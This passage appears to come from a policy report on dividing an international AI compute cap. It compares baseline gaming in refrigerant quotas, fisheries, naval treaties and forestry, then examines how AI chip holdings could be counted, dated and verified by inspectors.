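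Other evidence that might seem to point to quota-seeking also fits stockpiling. A newcomer had no past imports to earn it allowances in the general pool, so it might have imported in 2021 because that could have been its last chance to do so freely. The choice of gas would also be hard to interpret. A company trying to raise its baseline would prefer gases with a strong warming effect, because EPA counted them in CO₂ equivalent. A stockpiler would prefer the same gases, because importing them later would use the most allowances.

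Whatever the motive, the stock was large compared with the cap. Net supply in 2021 exceeded the 2020 level by 152 million tonnes, while the cap for 2022 was about 273 million. If demand had stayed at its 2020 level, the extra gas could have covered the entire shortfall in 2022 and 2023 and more than half of the much larger one in 2024. Companies could therefore postpone much of the cap's effect, even though they couldn't manipulate the reference level in the law.

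The same tactic could be used against a compute cap that restricted only the production or sale of new chips, because owners could keep using chips they bought before it took effect. A limit on how many chips a party may run would also cover those chips.

### The dispute over 2020

EPA gave importers no quota for the 2021 surge, and it excluded 2020 as well. IGas Holdings challenged only the exclusion of 2020. In the first rule, EPA had left that year out simply because it had not finished checking the data. By 2023 that reason was much weaker, and EPA mainly argued instead that the pandemic had distorted trade, that companies had probably stockpiled because they expected a law, and that changing the years used to set quotas would disrupt the market just as the cap fell from 90 to 60 per cent of the reference level.

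Companies had some warning in 2020. A House committee held a hearing on HFC legislation in January, two senators proposed the AIM Act as an amendment to an energy bill in March, and senators announced a deal in September. But the totals show no rush, as imports fell from 148 to 144 million tonnes and net supply fell from 314 to 309 million. IGas Holdings objected that EPA was using stockpiling to explain both high imports in 2021 and normal imports in 2020, by claiming that the pandemic had hidden the stockpiling in 2020.

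EPA answered in its *Initial Brief for U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) that the totals hid changes among companies. IGas Holdings had increased its imports, and four other allowance holders had imported over 20 per cent more in 2020 than in their previous best year. These changes matter when quotas depend on shares, because one company can inflate its figure while another's shrinks and the total hardly moves. The same would happen with chips if B outbid A and C in a sold-out market.

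Even so, growth of 20 per cent at a few companies is weak evidence of gaming. IGas Holdings' customers serviced older air conditioners that needed more gas each year, and a company with reliable suppliers could have gained business from rivals during the pandemic. EPA would have needed records of inventories or orders to show that these importers were buying more than they could sell.

IGas Holdings also argued that if companies' expectation of a law made the 2020 data suspect, it made data from earlier years suspect too. President Obama had announced plans to cut HFC emissions in 2013, and EPA had banned some uses in 2015. In October 2016 countries agreed to a worldwide phasedown in the Kigali Amendment, an addition to the ozone treaty. In February 2018 senators introduced an early version of the AIM Act that already included tradable allowances. EPA had conceded in 2021 that a far-sighted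 company might have been stockpiling in any year. It still used data up to 2019, and relied on averaging to soften the effect of unusual years.

This criticism of EPA's reasoning is fair, but any stockpiling before 2020 appears to have been limited. Imports rose from 106 million tonnes in 2016 to 148 million in 2018, but American production fell over the same period, so part of the increase replaced domestic gas. Net supply in 2019 was only about 8 per cent above its level in 2015, before the Kigali Amendment. No year in that period resembled 2021, although individual companies could have been building up stocks, as EPA suspected for 2020.

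Producers and importers each favoured years that suited their own business. Importers had grown since 2013, while domestic producers had lost ground. According to IGas Holdings, the American chemicals company Honeywell at first wanted quotas based on 2011 to 2013, and it ended up with 29.3 per cent of the 2024 consumption allowances. Another producer, Arkema, told EPA that companies had tried to "game the system" in 2020 and 2021. Arkema may have been right, but a competitor's accusation is not independent evidence, because every allowance an importer gained would have come from another company.

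Negotiators dividing a compute cap would face the same difficulty. A state that built its data centres early could say that a rival's recent purchases were meant to inflate its baseline, while the rival could say they were ordinary growth. The totals would not show which was right. Records such as orders and plans for using the chips might, but they would be mostly confidential. In the HFC case, too, EPA blacked out the company figures in the public version of its brief.

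### What the appeals court decided

On 1 August 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge. It held that EPA had reasonably excluded 2020 because the pandemic and supply problems had made the year unrepresentative of companies' market shares. As a separate ground, it held that adding the year could disrupt a market in which companies had already adapted to their quotas. IGas Holdings had hurt its own case by calling 2020 "anomalous" in its comments.

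The court declined to examine EPA's claim that companies had stockpiled in 2020. Pan explained in a footnote that the other reasons were enough. The ruling therefore does not establish that importers tried to win larger quotas, or even that they stockpiled. The court also did not have to rule on 2021, because IGas Holdings asked only for 2020 to be included.

The judges also applied a lenient standard. They asked whether EPA had given a reasonable explanation, not whether it had picked the best years, and they did not require a study of how much each company's quota would change. In 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a refrigerant case aimed at curbing EPA's powers, which left in place a lower-court ruling in the agency's favour on the AIM Act (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

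An American regulator can therefore leave recent years out when it sets quotas, without proving that anyone cheated. If an international agreement had no court to rule on the choice of years, a state that lost quota because of that choice might refuse to sign.

EPA will soon have to decide again how to divide allowances, this time for 2029 onwards. It had not issued a rule by July 2026, when it released its *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026). Companies that expect recent activity to count have a reason to import more now, but they can do so only by using more of their existing allowances or buying others. Most holders have let some of their allowances expire unused each year, so there is little sign of a race so far. Many may still expect EPA to keep basing allowances on the old years, or may have had enough gas in storage.

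### China's baseline was known in advance

In 2016, the Kigali Amendment named the baseline years for each group of countries, whereas American importers had to guess which years would count. For China and most other developing countries, the baseline is average HFC production or consumption in 2020 to 2022, plus 65 per cent of an older baseline for the previous generation of refrigerants. China had to freeze production and consumption at the baseline in 2024, and its first cut, of 10 per cent, is due in 2029.

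This arrangement gives a much stronger incentive than the American one. An extra tonne made in one of the three years raises China's production baseline by a third of a tonne, so the national cap grows with output. Producers could also expect their quotas to depend on past output, since that was how China had divided its cap on the previous generation of refrigerants. In late 2023 the environment ministry based the 2024 quotas on what each company had made in 2020 to 2022.

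Producing one extra tonne in a single baseline year earns a producer rights for decades. If the producer keeps its share, it can make an additional third of a tonne every year from 2024 to 2028, and smaller amounts as the cap tightens in 2029, 2035 and 2040. These rights add up to about 5.5 tonnes by the end of 2044. Discounted to 2021 at 10 per cent a year, they are worth about as much as the right to make two tonnes immediately. If the right to make one tonne were worth 5,000 yuan, a producer could lose up to about 10,000 yuan on the extra tonne and still profit overall.

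Chinese producers and market analysts commonly describe 2020 to 2022 as a fight for quota, in which companies ran new plants and accepted prices near or below cost. The market for R32, the main refrigerant in new home air conditioners, broadly fits that account. Producers' R32 quotas for 2024 totaled roughly 240,000 tonnes, reflecting their average output in the baseline years. By the end of 2022, their plants could make about twice that much a year. R32 sold for roughly 10,000 to 15,000 yuan a tonne during most of the period, and for over 40,000 yuan by the end of 2024.

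These figures are approximate, and they don't prove that companies sold at a loss to win quota. Too many new plants would have pushed prices down even without a quota, especially when the pandemic weakened demand. A company with an idle plant may also sell below its full cost because the price still covers materials and power. The later rise in price doesn't prove it either, since a binding cap raises prices whether or not producers inflated their baselines. Stronger evidence would be individual companies making extra gas at prices that didn't cover even materials and power, then stopping when the baseline period ended.

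From January 2022, the Chinese government barred companies from building or enlarging plants to make several common HFCs for refrigeration and similar uses. By then the baseline period had only a year left, and companies could still increase output at their existing plants.

The Chinese race may also have contributed to the American import surge. Gas that China exported in 2021 counted towards its production baseline, so Chinese producers had a reason to sell cheaply abroad in the same year that American importers wanted to stock up. This link is inferred from the timing and the rules. At least one company had interests in both countries. IGas Holdings disclosed in its brief that Zhejiang Juhua, one of China's largest refrigerant makers, part-owned its American distribution business, but this does not show that the two companies coordinated their sales.

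China's experience suggests that manufacturers will build plants ahead of a cap if they know the baseline years early enough and will receive the quotas themselves. Refrigerant makers gained a lasting right to produce, which could make up for several bad years. If AI quotas were based on chip holdings, the lasting right would go to the chips' owners, so TSMC and Nvidia would have no such reward for adding factories. That could change if a treaty also capped chip production and divided the cap among manufacturers by past output.

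## Did fishing fleets, navies and landowners act ahead of limits?

Some owners of fishing boats and forests acted early when they expected a limit, but the measured effects are mostly modest. Navies had less opportunity, because a battleship took more than three years to build. Of these cases, fishing most resembles the refrigerant trade, since quotas are usually based on past catches. In the naval case, states bargained over large, durable machines, as they would over chips. The forest owners had no quota to win and only wanted to avoid a restriction.

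### Fishing for catch history

Many governments cap a fishery's yearly catch and divide it into tradable quotas. *How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?* (Lynham 2013) collected the rules for 158 large fisheries that had adopted such quotas by 2004. About 54 per cent divided the catch solely by past landings, and 91 per cent used past landings at least in part. A boat owner who expects quotas therefore has a reason to land more fish before they begin.

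From 1985 to 1987, Iceland let vessel owners swap their quota for limits on fishing effort, and then earn a larger quota by catching a lot under those limits. Lynham doesn't estimate how much more fish they caught as a result.

The numbers are better for surf clams, which boats dredge from the seabed off the American mid-Atlantic coast. From the mid-1980s, it was clear that regulators would give individual vessels free quotas based on past catches. A moratorium had frozen the number of licences since 1979, but some licensed boats were idle, and their owners could earn quota by sending them out again.

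In *A Tale of Two Clams* (2005), Brandt compared the years before, during and after the quota negotiations. She used the ocean quahog, another clam, as a comparison because quahog fishers did not expect quotas. Productivity here means the catch from a given amount of boats, fuel, gear and labour.

| | 1980–84 (before negotiations) | 1985–89 (during negotiations) | 1990–95 (under quotas) |
|---|---|---|---|
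| Active surf clam vessels (median) | 119 | 138 | 56 |
| Surf clam productivity index | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Quahog productivity index | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.05 |

During the negotiations, the surf clam fleet grew by 16 per cent and its productivity fell by 5.5 per cent, while the quahog fleet's fell by 1.2 per cent. Brandt concludes that owners brought back idle boats to establish catch records, then retired them once they had their quotas. Because regulators also capped the total catch each year, the extra boats mostly took clams that other boats would have caught. Chip buyers in a sold-out market would likewise compete for shares of a nearly fixed supply.

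However, the fleet might have grown anyway. Regulators cut each vessel's permitted fishing time by 88 per cent between 1983 and 1986, so an owner needed more boats to land the same catch. The average surf clam harvest was also 31 per cent larger in 1985–89 than in 1980–84, according to an earlier draft, Brandt (2003). The fall in productivity was small too, at about a third of the index's standard deviation in the early 1980s. Owners probably did fish to gain quota, but it is hard to say how much of the change this explains.

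In 2005, regulators of the red snapper fishery in the Gulf of Mexico announced that tradable quotas would begin in 2007 and would depend on catches up to 2004. *Did tradable quota rights really affect fleet size?* (Dakhlia and Marvasti, 2022) reports that the number of active vessels fell from 960 to 800 between 2004 and 2006. The decline came before the quotas began but after new catches had stopped counting towards them, which is consistent with some owners having fished mainly to build a catch record. But Hurricanes Katrina and Rita also damaged boats and harbours along the Gulf coast in 2005, which could account for part of the drop.

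Dakhlia and Marvasti also simulated how large the race might have been. They assumed the right to catch one pound of fish every year would rent for $1.50 a year, which makes it worth $15 at a discount rate of 10 per cent. A fisher who had to catch a pound in each of 15 years to earn that right would gain an extra $1 per pound, on top of a market price of just over $3. In their model, this bonus made the fleet 40 to 50 per cent larger.

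That figure shows the effect a race could have if fishers valued future quotas that highly throughout the period. For much of that time, though, they could not know whether catching another pound of fish would ever earn them any quota. In the 1990s regulators approved an earlier plan that would have based quotas only on catches from 1990 to 1992, and Congress then blocked new quota programmes until 2000.

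This uncertainty may deter owners from making large investments. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee could not recall fishers investing ahead of quotas to get a bigger share, and called the idea "pretty risky" (openparliament.ca). One person's memory is weak evidence. It also doesn't contradict the surf clam case, because owners there already had the boats, and sending out an idle boat risks much less money than buying a new one.

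### Battleships at the Washington Conference

The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 came closer than any fishery to setting quotas for states based on their holdings. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The long-run limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had proposed that the quotas reflect the navies' existing strength.

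The powers then had to decide how to count ships under construction. American experts counted an unfinished ship in proportion to how much of it was complete, so a half-built 40,000-ton battleship counted as 20,000 tons. This suited the United States, which was building 15 capital ships. Japan's naval experts wanted Japan to have 70 per cent of the American tonnage and argued that only finished ships should count.

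Counting unfinished ships could change the ratio between two navies, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one navy has 500,000 tons of finished ships and another has 350,000, or 70 per cent as much. The larger navy is also building 300,000 tons and the smaller one 100,000, all of it half complete. If half of that unfinished tonnage counts, the totals become 650,000 and 400,000 tons, and the smaller navy's ratio falls to 62 per cent. Negotiators of a compute cap could have a similar argument about unfinished data centres.

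The negotiators started from existing fleets, but the final ratios also depended on bargaining. Japan accepted 60 per cent, partly in return for a ban on new fortifications at many American, British and Japanese bases in the Pacific. American codebreakers had been reading the Japanese delegates' instructions, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for that figure if necessary. Italy got the same long-run limit as France, although the French fleet was larger.

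The sharpest dispute over counting was about a Japanese battleship, the Mutsu. Japan had commissioned it on 24 October 1921, 19 days before the conference opened, but Hughes put it on the list of unfinished ships to scrap. American and British experts maintained that some work remained, while the Japanese delegates insisted that it was complete. The ship was also popular in Japan, where schoolchildren had donated money towards it. Japan eventually kept the Mutsu and agreed to scrap an older battleship, the Settsu.

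The other two leading navies received new ships in return. The Mutsu was one of the few ships with 16-inch guns, the most powerful on any battleship then in service. The United States completed two more ships with such guns, the Colorado and the West Virginia, and scrapped two older ones. Britain, which had none, was allowed to build two, the Nelson and the Rodney, and gave up four older ships once the new ones were finished.

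| Capital ships kept (tons) | Before the exchange of ships | After it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,850 |
| Britain | 580,450 | 558,950 |

Britain's total fell, but it replaced four ageing ships with two of the strongest in the world. The settlement also raised the long-run limits by 5 per cent from the 500,000, 500,000 and 300,000 tons that Hughes had first proposed. Japan saved a valuable ship without improving its ratio. As in the three-party example where the cap grows with holdings, the negotiators settled a dispute over one party's holdings partly by raising everyone's limit.

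There is little sign that any power sped up building to improve its ratio. The Mutsu is the most likely case, since the shipyard could have hurried the final weeks of work. But the ship took about 41 months to build, compared with about 39 for its sister ship, the Nagato. The American government first sounded out the other powers in July 1921, four months before the conference. A navy that began a battleship then could not have finished it until about 1924.

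The big building programmes also began too early to be a response to the conference. Congress approved the American one in 1916, and Japan had funded its expansion by 1920. Britain did order four battlecruisers in the weeks before the conference, and suspended work on them six days after it opened. The order may have been partly a bargaining move, but Parliament had voted the money that summer. Barely started ships would also have earned almost no credit under the American method.

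Starting a ship could also be an expensive mistake. Hughes offered to scrap all 15 unfinished American ships, on which the government had already spent more than $330 million.

The treaty left room for a slower race in cruisers, which are smaller warships. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a navy could have, and the leading navies built many more during the 1920s. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then capped the total tonnage of each navy's heavy cruisers. Japan's limit of 108,400 tons exactly matched the 12 it had built or was building. The United States had finished only a handful but got 180,000 tons. Building early may have helped Japan secure its limit, but a country could also get a large quota for ships it did not yet have. Navies wanted cruisers for fighting anyway, so the building boom is not clear evidence of baseline inflation.

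### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers arrive

Some rushes, like those before the chip export controls, happen even though acting early earns no quota. *Fishing activity skyrocketed ahead of ban in South Pacific area* (2018) reports that fishing rose by 130 per cent in the Phoenix Islands Protected Area before a complete ban. The extra fishing set back the expected recovery of fish stocks by 18 months. Fishers had no share of a future catch to gain, so they were taking fish while it was still allowed.

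American forest owners had a similar reason to hurry. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects listed animals, and officials and courts have interpreted it to protect their habitat too. If a protected bird lives on an owner's land, the owner may be barred from cutting the trees. An owner of identical land without the bird can still cut them, and doing so prevents the bird from moving in.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied how protecting the red-cockaded woodpecker affected forests in North Carolina. The bird usually nests in pines more than 70 years old and can travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. Guidelines from 1985 required private owners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. The timber they had to leave standing for one colony could be worth $30,000 to $200,000.

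In Lueck and Michael's model, an owner cuts early when

q × (B − A) > C.

Here q is the probability that woodpeckers arrive and officials find them, B is the value of the land if the owner can cut later, A is its value under the restrictions, and C is the cost of cutting too soon. With a one-in-five chance of losing $100,000, cutting early pays if it costs less than $20,000. This is the same kind of test as the purchase condition for chips, except that the landowner is avoiding a loss rather than gaining a quota.

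Lueck and Michael tested the model with government surveys of 1,199 randomly selected private forest plots. Surveyors visited each plot in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90, and owners had cut 385 of them in between. Lueck and Michael counted the known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, then compared plots with many and few colonies nearby, allowing for the trees' age, species and value, the quality of the land and the type of owner.

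Lueck and Michael estimated a 44.1 per cent chance that the owner of a 50-year-old stand with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles would cut it during the period. With 171 colonies within that distance, the chance was 50.9 per cent. Owners also cut stands 2.5 to 3.3 years younger in areas with many woodpeckers than in areas with few. Lueck and Michael think this average difference probably reflects large changes by a small number of owners. If a tenth of owners had cut their trees at 40 years instead of 70, the average age would have fallen by three years.

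The effect was statistically significant for colonies within 10 or 15 miles, but not within 5. Lueck and Michael suggest that some of the closest plots were already under restrictions, which would hide early cutting. A weakness of the study is that the plots with the most woodpeckers nearby were concentrated in the five Sandhills counties, where owners might have differed in ways the data did not capture.

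Cutting early probably cost many owners little money, because a landowner interested only in timber would normally cut southern pine at 30 to 35 years. Those who kept older trees often did so for hunting or scenery, and could earn more from timber by cutting sooner. Early cutting mainly harmed the woodpeckers. Lueck and Michael estimate that the extra cutting removed enough habitat to support 25 to 76 colonies, in a state that had about 1,200.

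Lueck and Michael (2004), in *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, repeated the test with a survey of 530 landowners covering 1993 to 1997, but found little evidence of early cutting. Going from few woodpeckers to many lowered the age at cutting by about 0.7 years, compared with 2.0 years in a similar analysis of the 1980s data. The later estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the method that properly accounted for trees still standing.

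The effect may have been weaker because the survey had less information about the trees, or because officials had relaxed the rules. In 1992 they drafted guidelines that roughly halved the amount of old forest an owner had to protect. In 1995 they introduced "Safe Harbor" agreements, under which an owner who promised to protect the woodpeckers already on the land would face no further restrictions if more arrived. The two datasets are too different to show that the policy change caused the weaker effect.

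Another survey result supports the idea that owners responded to incentives. Some owners sell fallen pine needles as garden mulch, which they can do without disturbing woodpeckers. Those owners showed no sign of cutting early near woodpecker colonies and may even have kept their trees longer.

### Which cases are most like chips?

The cases differ in how much warning people had, what it cost them to act early, how easily officials could measure the result, and whether acting early raised a quota.

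| Case | Warning | Cost of acting early | Ease of measurement | Did acting early raise the quota? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surf clams | About four years | Low for owners with idle boats | Good, because vessels kept logbooks | Yes |
| Red snapper | More than a decade, with interruptions | Moderate, mainly the cost of running extra boats | Fairly good, because vessels reported catches | Yes, for catches up to 2004 |
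| Battleships | About four months | Very high, and construction took over three years | Easy for finished ships, disputed for unfinished ones | Hardly, since Japan kept the Mutsu but its ratio did not improve |
| Woodpecker habitat | Years, but no fixed date for any one owner | Often low, because owners could sell the timber | Cutting was easy to see, but officials had to find the birds | No, it only avoided a restriction |

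Chips are more like clam boats than battleships in the cost and speed of acquiring them before a limit. A buyer that outbids others can get chips within months and resell them later, whereas a navy could not quickly buy a modern battleship on any market. The naval case is a poor guide to how fast states could react to a compute cap, but a better guide to how they would argue over the count.

Warning time matters mainly relative to how long the action takes. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report that landowners in North Carolina rushed to drain wetlands in 1999, after the state proposed stricter rules. Within a few months, they developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they normally did in a year. Four months was more than enough time to dig ditches, but building a battleship takes far longer.

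The prospect of a larger quota gives people another reason to act, but the four cases are too different to show how much it adds. Good measurement can encourage people to buy chips rather than overstate their holdings. Regulators used recorded catches for clam boats, so the boats had to go out and fish, while European factories could overstate their past emissions.

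## Can chip holdings on a given date be counted reliably?

Inspectors could probably count most of the world's AI chips with existing methods, because most are in a small number of large data centres. It would be harder to agree which state or firm each chip counts for, and to prove who held it on a past date. Perhaps a million H100-equivalents have no known owner. That is only about 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, but roughly as much as Chinese companies were known to own.

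### Owner, operator or host country

A chip can count towards the holdings of its owner's country, its operator's country (the operator is the firm that runs software on it) or the country of the data centre that houses it. Suppose an American cloud company owns a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia and rents all of it to a Chinese firm. Suppose also that the compute cap equals the world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so a country gets one unit of quota for each H100-equivalent it is credited with.

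| Counting rule | Who gets the 100,000 units | How much they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | United States | Less than 1% of its quota |
| Operator | China | About 9% on top of the chips its companies own |
| Host country | Malaysia | Possibly a large part of its quota |

Location is the easiest of these to check, since an inspector can visit the building. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI has each party register the clusters within its jurisdiction, but it sets no quotas. If quotas were based on holdings, the same rule would give Malaysia rights to computing power that its own firms neither own nor use, and any state could raise its quota by attracting foreign data centres before the baseline date.

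Ownership can be hard to establish. Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers, installed many of them in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Before the November 2026 American rule on remote access, this was generally legal if neither the owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. But Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Negotiators would have to decide whether such chips count towards Singapore's holdings or those of whoever financed them.

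Counting by operator would affect a large share of the market. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent, not including capacity set aside for leading American AI developers. Many rentals stay within one country, so they would move quota between firms but not between countries. Rentals can also be short, so a firm could rent extra chips for the baseline date at a fraction of the price of buying them. A count by operator would therefore need to average use over many months.

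The cap also has to assign chips to countries by the same rule as the count. If the United States received quota for the Malaysian cluster but the treaty limited the chips running in each country, Malaysia would have 100,000 units on its territory and no quota for them.

### Stored, broken and unfinished capacity

By the end of 2025, companies had sold 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents that were probably not yet running, so whether stored chips are counted could change the total by a fifth or more. Stored chips are also hard to inspect. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in December 2026 that staff visiting Megaspeed had found boxes of chips awaiting installation. According to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026), Huang said the staff suspected Megaspeed of trying to stop them from inspecting some of the boxes. Treaty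 inspectors would need the right to open such boxes, or the rules could exclude chips from the count until their owner installs them.

Counting chip holdings requires deciding whether to include chips on order. The naval powers faced a similar problem in 1921, when they disagreed about whether Japan's battleship Mutsu was finished. Orders are a worse measure than unfinished ships because a buyer can place an order cheaply and cancel it later. Chinese companies received less than a third of the H20 chips they reportedly ordered in early 2025, so a count based on orders would have credited them with more than three times as many as they received.

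The count also needs a rule for broken chips. The MIRI draft treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so that none can drop off the register unnoticed. That makes sense for a limit on use, but under a quota it would reward owners for keeping broken chips. A quota system could instead keep those chips on the register without granting any quota for them.

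### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

The usual method converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), for example, counts 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips as 126 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk uses the same method but cautions against relying on operations per second alone.

The size of a country's chip holdings depends heavily on how chips are compared. By peak speed, China's 1.5 million H20s count as only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. But an H20 moves data to and from its memory about 1.2 times as fast as an H100, so by memory speed the same chips would count as about 1.8 million. Both measures are valid, since peak speed matters more for training, while memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model for users. China would want to count by memory speed, and the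 United States would want to count by peak speed.

### Declaring too many chips or too few

Before the baseline date of a holdings-based quota, parties are more tempted to overstate their chip holdings than to hide chips, because a higher count brings a larger quota and no limit yet applies. After that date, hiding chips becomes the stronger temptation, because undeclared chips escape the limit that inspections enforce, and declaring extra ones brings no benefit unless the parties plan another count.

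The quota formula gives a rough idea of how the two interact. Suppose again that a unit of quota is worth $100,000, the cap equals total holdings, and a party has a fifth of all chips. Declaring one more chip brings it 0.8 units of quota, worth $80,000. That is the reward for inventing a chip, and it is also what the party gives up by hiding a real one. If a hidden chip did $100,000 worth of work, the party would gain only $20,000 by hiding it, before any penalty. In general,

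gain from hiding one chip = v × [1 − (K/H) × (1 − s)],

where v is the value of a unit of quota, K/H is the cap divided by total holdings, and s is the party's share of all chips.

If quotas did not depend on declared holdings, a party would gain the full $100,000 by hiding the chip. A holdings-based quota therefore makes parties more willing to reveal their chips. The effect is weak for a dominant holder, since a party with 90 per cent of all chips would still gain $90,000 by hiding one. A tight cap also weakens the effect. If the cap were half of total holdings and v stayed the same, the party with a fifth of the chips would gain $60,000 by hiding one. These sums are theoretical and leave out chips that a state wants for secret military work, which it might hide however much quota it lost.

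Using the same declaration to set a party's quota and to guide inspections would restrain exaggeration more than hiding. The party would have to produce every chip it claimed, and inspectors could check by visiting the declared sites, provided they went soon after the declaration. By contrast, European factories that were unsure of their past emissions had a reason to report the higher figure, and inspectors could not go back and measure those emissions. To find undeclared chips, however, inspectors would have to search everywhere outside the declared sites. Two separate declarations would be worse, since a party could give a high figure for its quota and a low one for inspection.

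### What can date a purchase

The MIRI draft gives parties 120 days to submit a register of their clusters, with the location, type and number of chips and, where available, their serial numbers. They would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The register could show holdings on any date after it was created. But it would not include purchase dates, so counting earlier holdings would require other evidence.

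| Evidence | What it dates | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Production and shipping records | Manufacture and first delivery | Later resales |
| Serial numbers | Manufacture, if matched with the maker's records | When the present owner bought the chip |
| Customs data | Arrival in a country | Domestic sales and exact chip models |
| Company accounts | The quarter of a sale or purchase | Individual chips |
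| Power use | When chips started running | Stored chips and who owns them |
| Site inspection | Presence on the day of the visit | Anything earlier |

Sellers' records are probably the best starting point, because few companies make AI chips and the servers that hold them. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of these records, and expect that even secret government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some stage. But the records may show only the first delivery. After a server with banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, its maker said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026).

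Customs data provide an independent check on what companies report. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that import records show $787 million worth of Nvidia chips arriving after that. Nvidia's statement may still be true, since the chips could have come from other sellers, but Megaspeed's holdings may have kept growing beyond what Nvidia, its main supplier, had accounted for.

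Two countries' customs data can also differ on the same trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might differences in how customs offices record goods that only pass through a country. An import record also doesn't show where a chip is now. Malaysia is investigating whether AI hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary has since left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

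Company accounts are not detailed enough to settle a dispute over when chips were bought. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January and it does not consistently report sales by chip, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes estimating how sales divide between chip models and spreading them across calendar quarters. If a party's holdings grew 2.6-fold a year, in line with the market, dating its purchases one quarter too early would add about 27 per cent to its counted holdings, and dating them one month too early would add about 8 per cent.

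Power use can show roughly when a large site started running. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates coarse power monitoring as usable now, but notes that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari also rates cloud companies' billing records as usable now. These records already list the type of chips a customer used and for how long, the information needed to count chips by operator. However, they do not cover companies that run their own chips.

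### What inspectors could do now

Counting chips is one of the easier tasks in verifying an AI agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that, if governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart consider most of the other methods they review to be years from ready, but those mainly concern what chips are doing.

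An appendix to the MIRI draft sets out how quickly authorities could register clusters of different sizes.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Methods rated very useful to national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | Day 1 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, satellite images, inspections |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
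| 100 | Day 100 | Mandatory reporting, inspections, paying owners to bring chips in |
| 16 | Year 2 | Mandatory reporting, paying owners, monitoring the black market |

This timetable is hard to reconcile with the draft's 120-day deadline for registering every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The delay would matter little for setting quotas, because the small clusters that take longest to find hold only a small part of total capacity. The one-day target for the largest sites also assumes that governments have already spent months locating them.

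Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious about undeclared sites. They conclude that outsiders can find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly from satellite images of cooling equipment, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. This threshold is based on a single analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively concealed it. Even a cluster of 100,000 would be only about half a per cent of the world total, so hiding it would barely change the quotas, though it could matter a great deal for a ban on large training runs.

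Counting chips without visiting them would need hardware that is not yet in place. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that could prove their rough location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world. This would require new chips or an added processor, and probably better security than current chips have. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure versions of such mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and possibly one or two years to fit to existing chips. Meters that count a chip's operations are further off. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. A holdings-based quota could do without such meters, because it depends on how many chips a party has, not what they compute.

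Nvidia's attempt to count Megaspeed's chips shows how a physical count works in practice. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia audited the company late that year at the American government's request and found about 86,000, as Grunewald recounts. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

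A year after the audit, outsiders still could not be sure where tens of thousands of one company's chips were. Treaty inspectors would have stronger powers than a supplier visiting its customer, and no commercial interest in the result. But they would have to do the same work for hundreds of companies.

### How many chips are missing?

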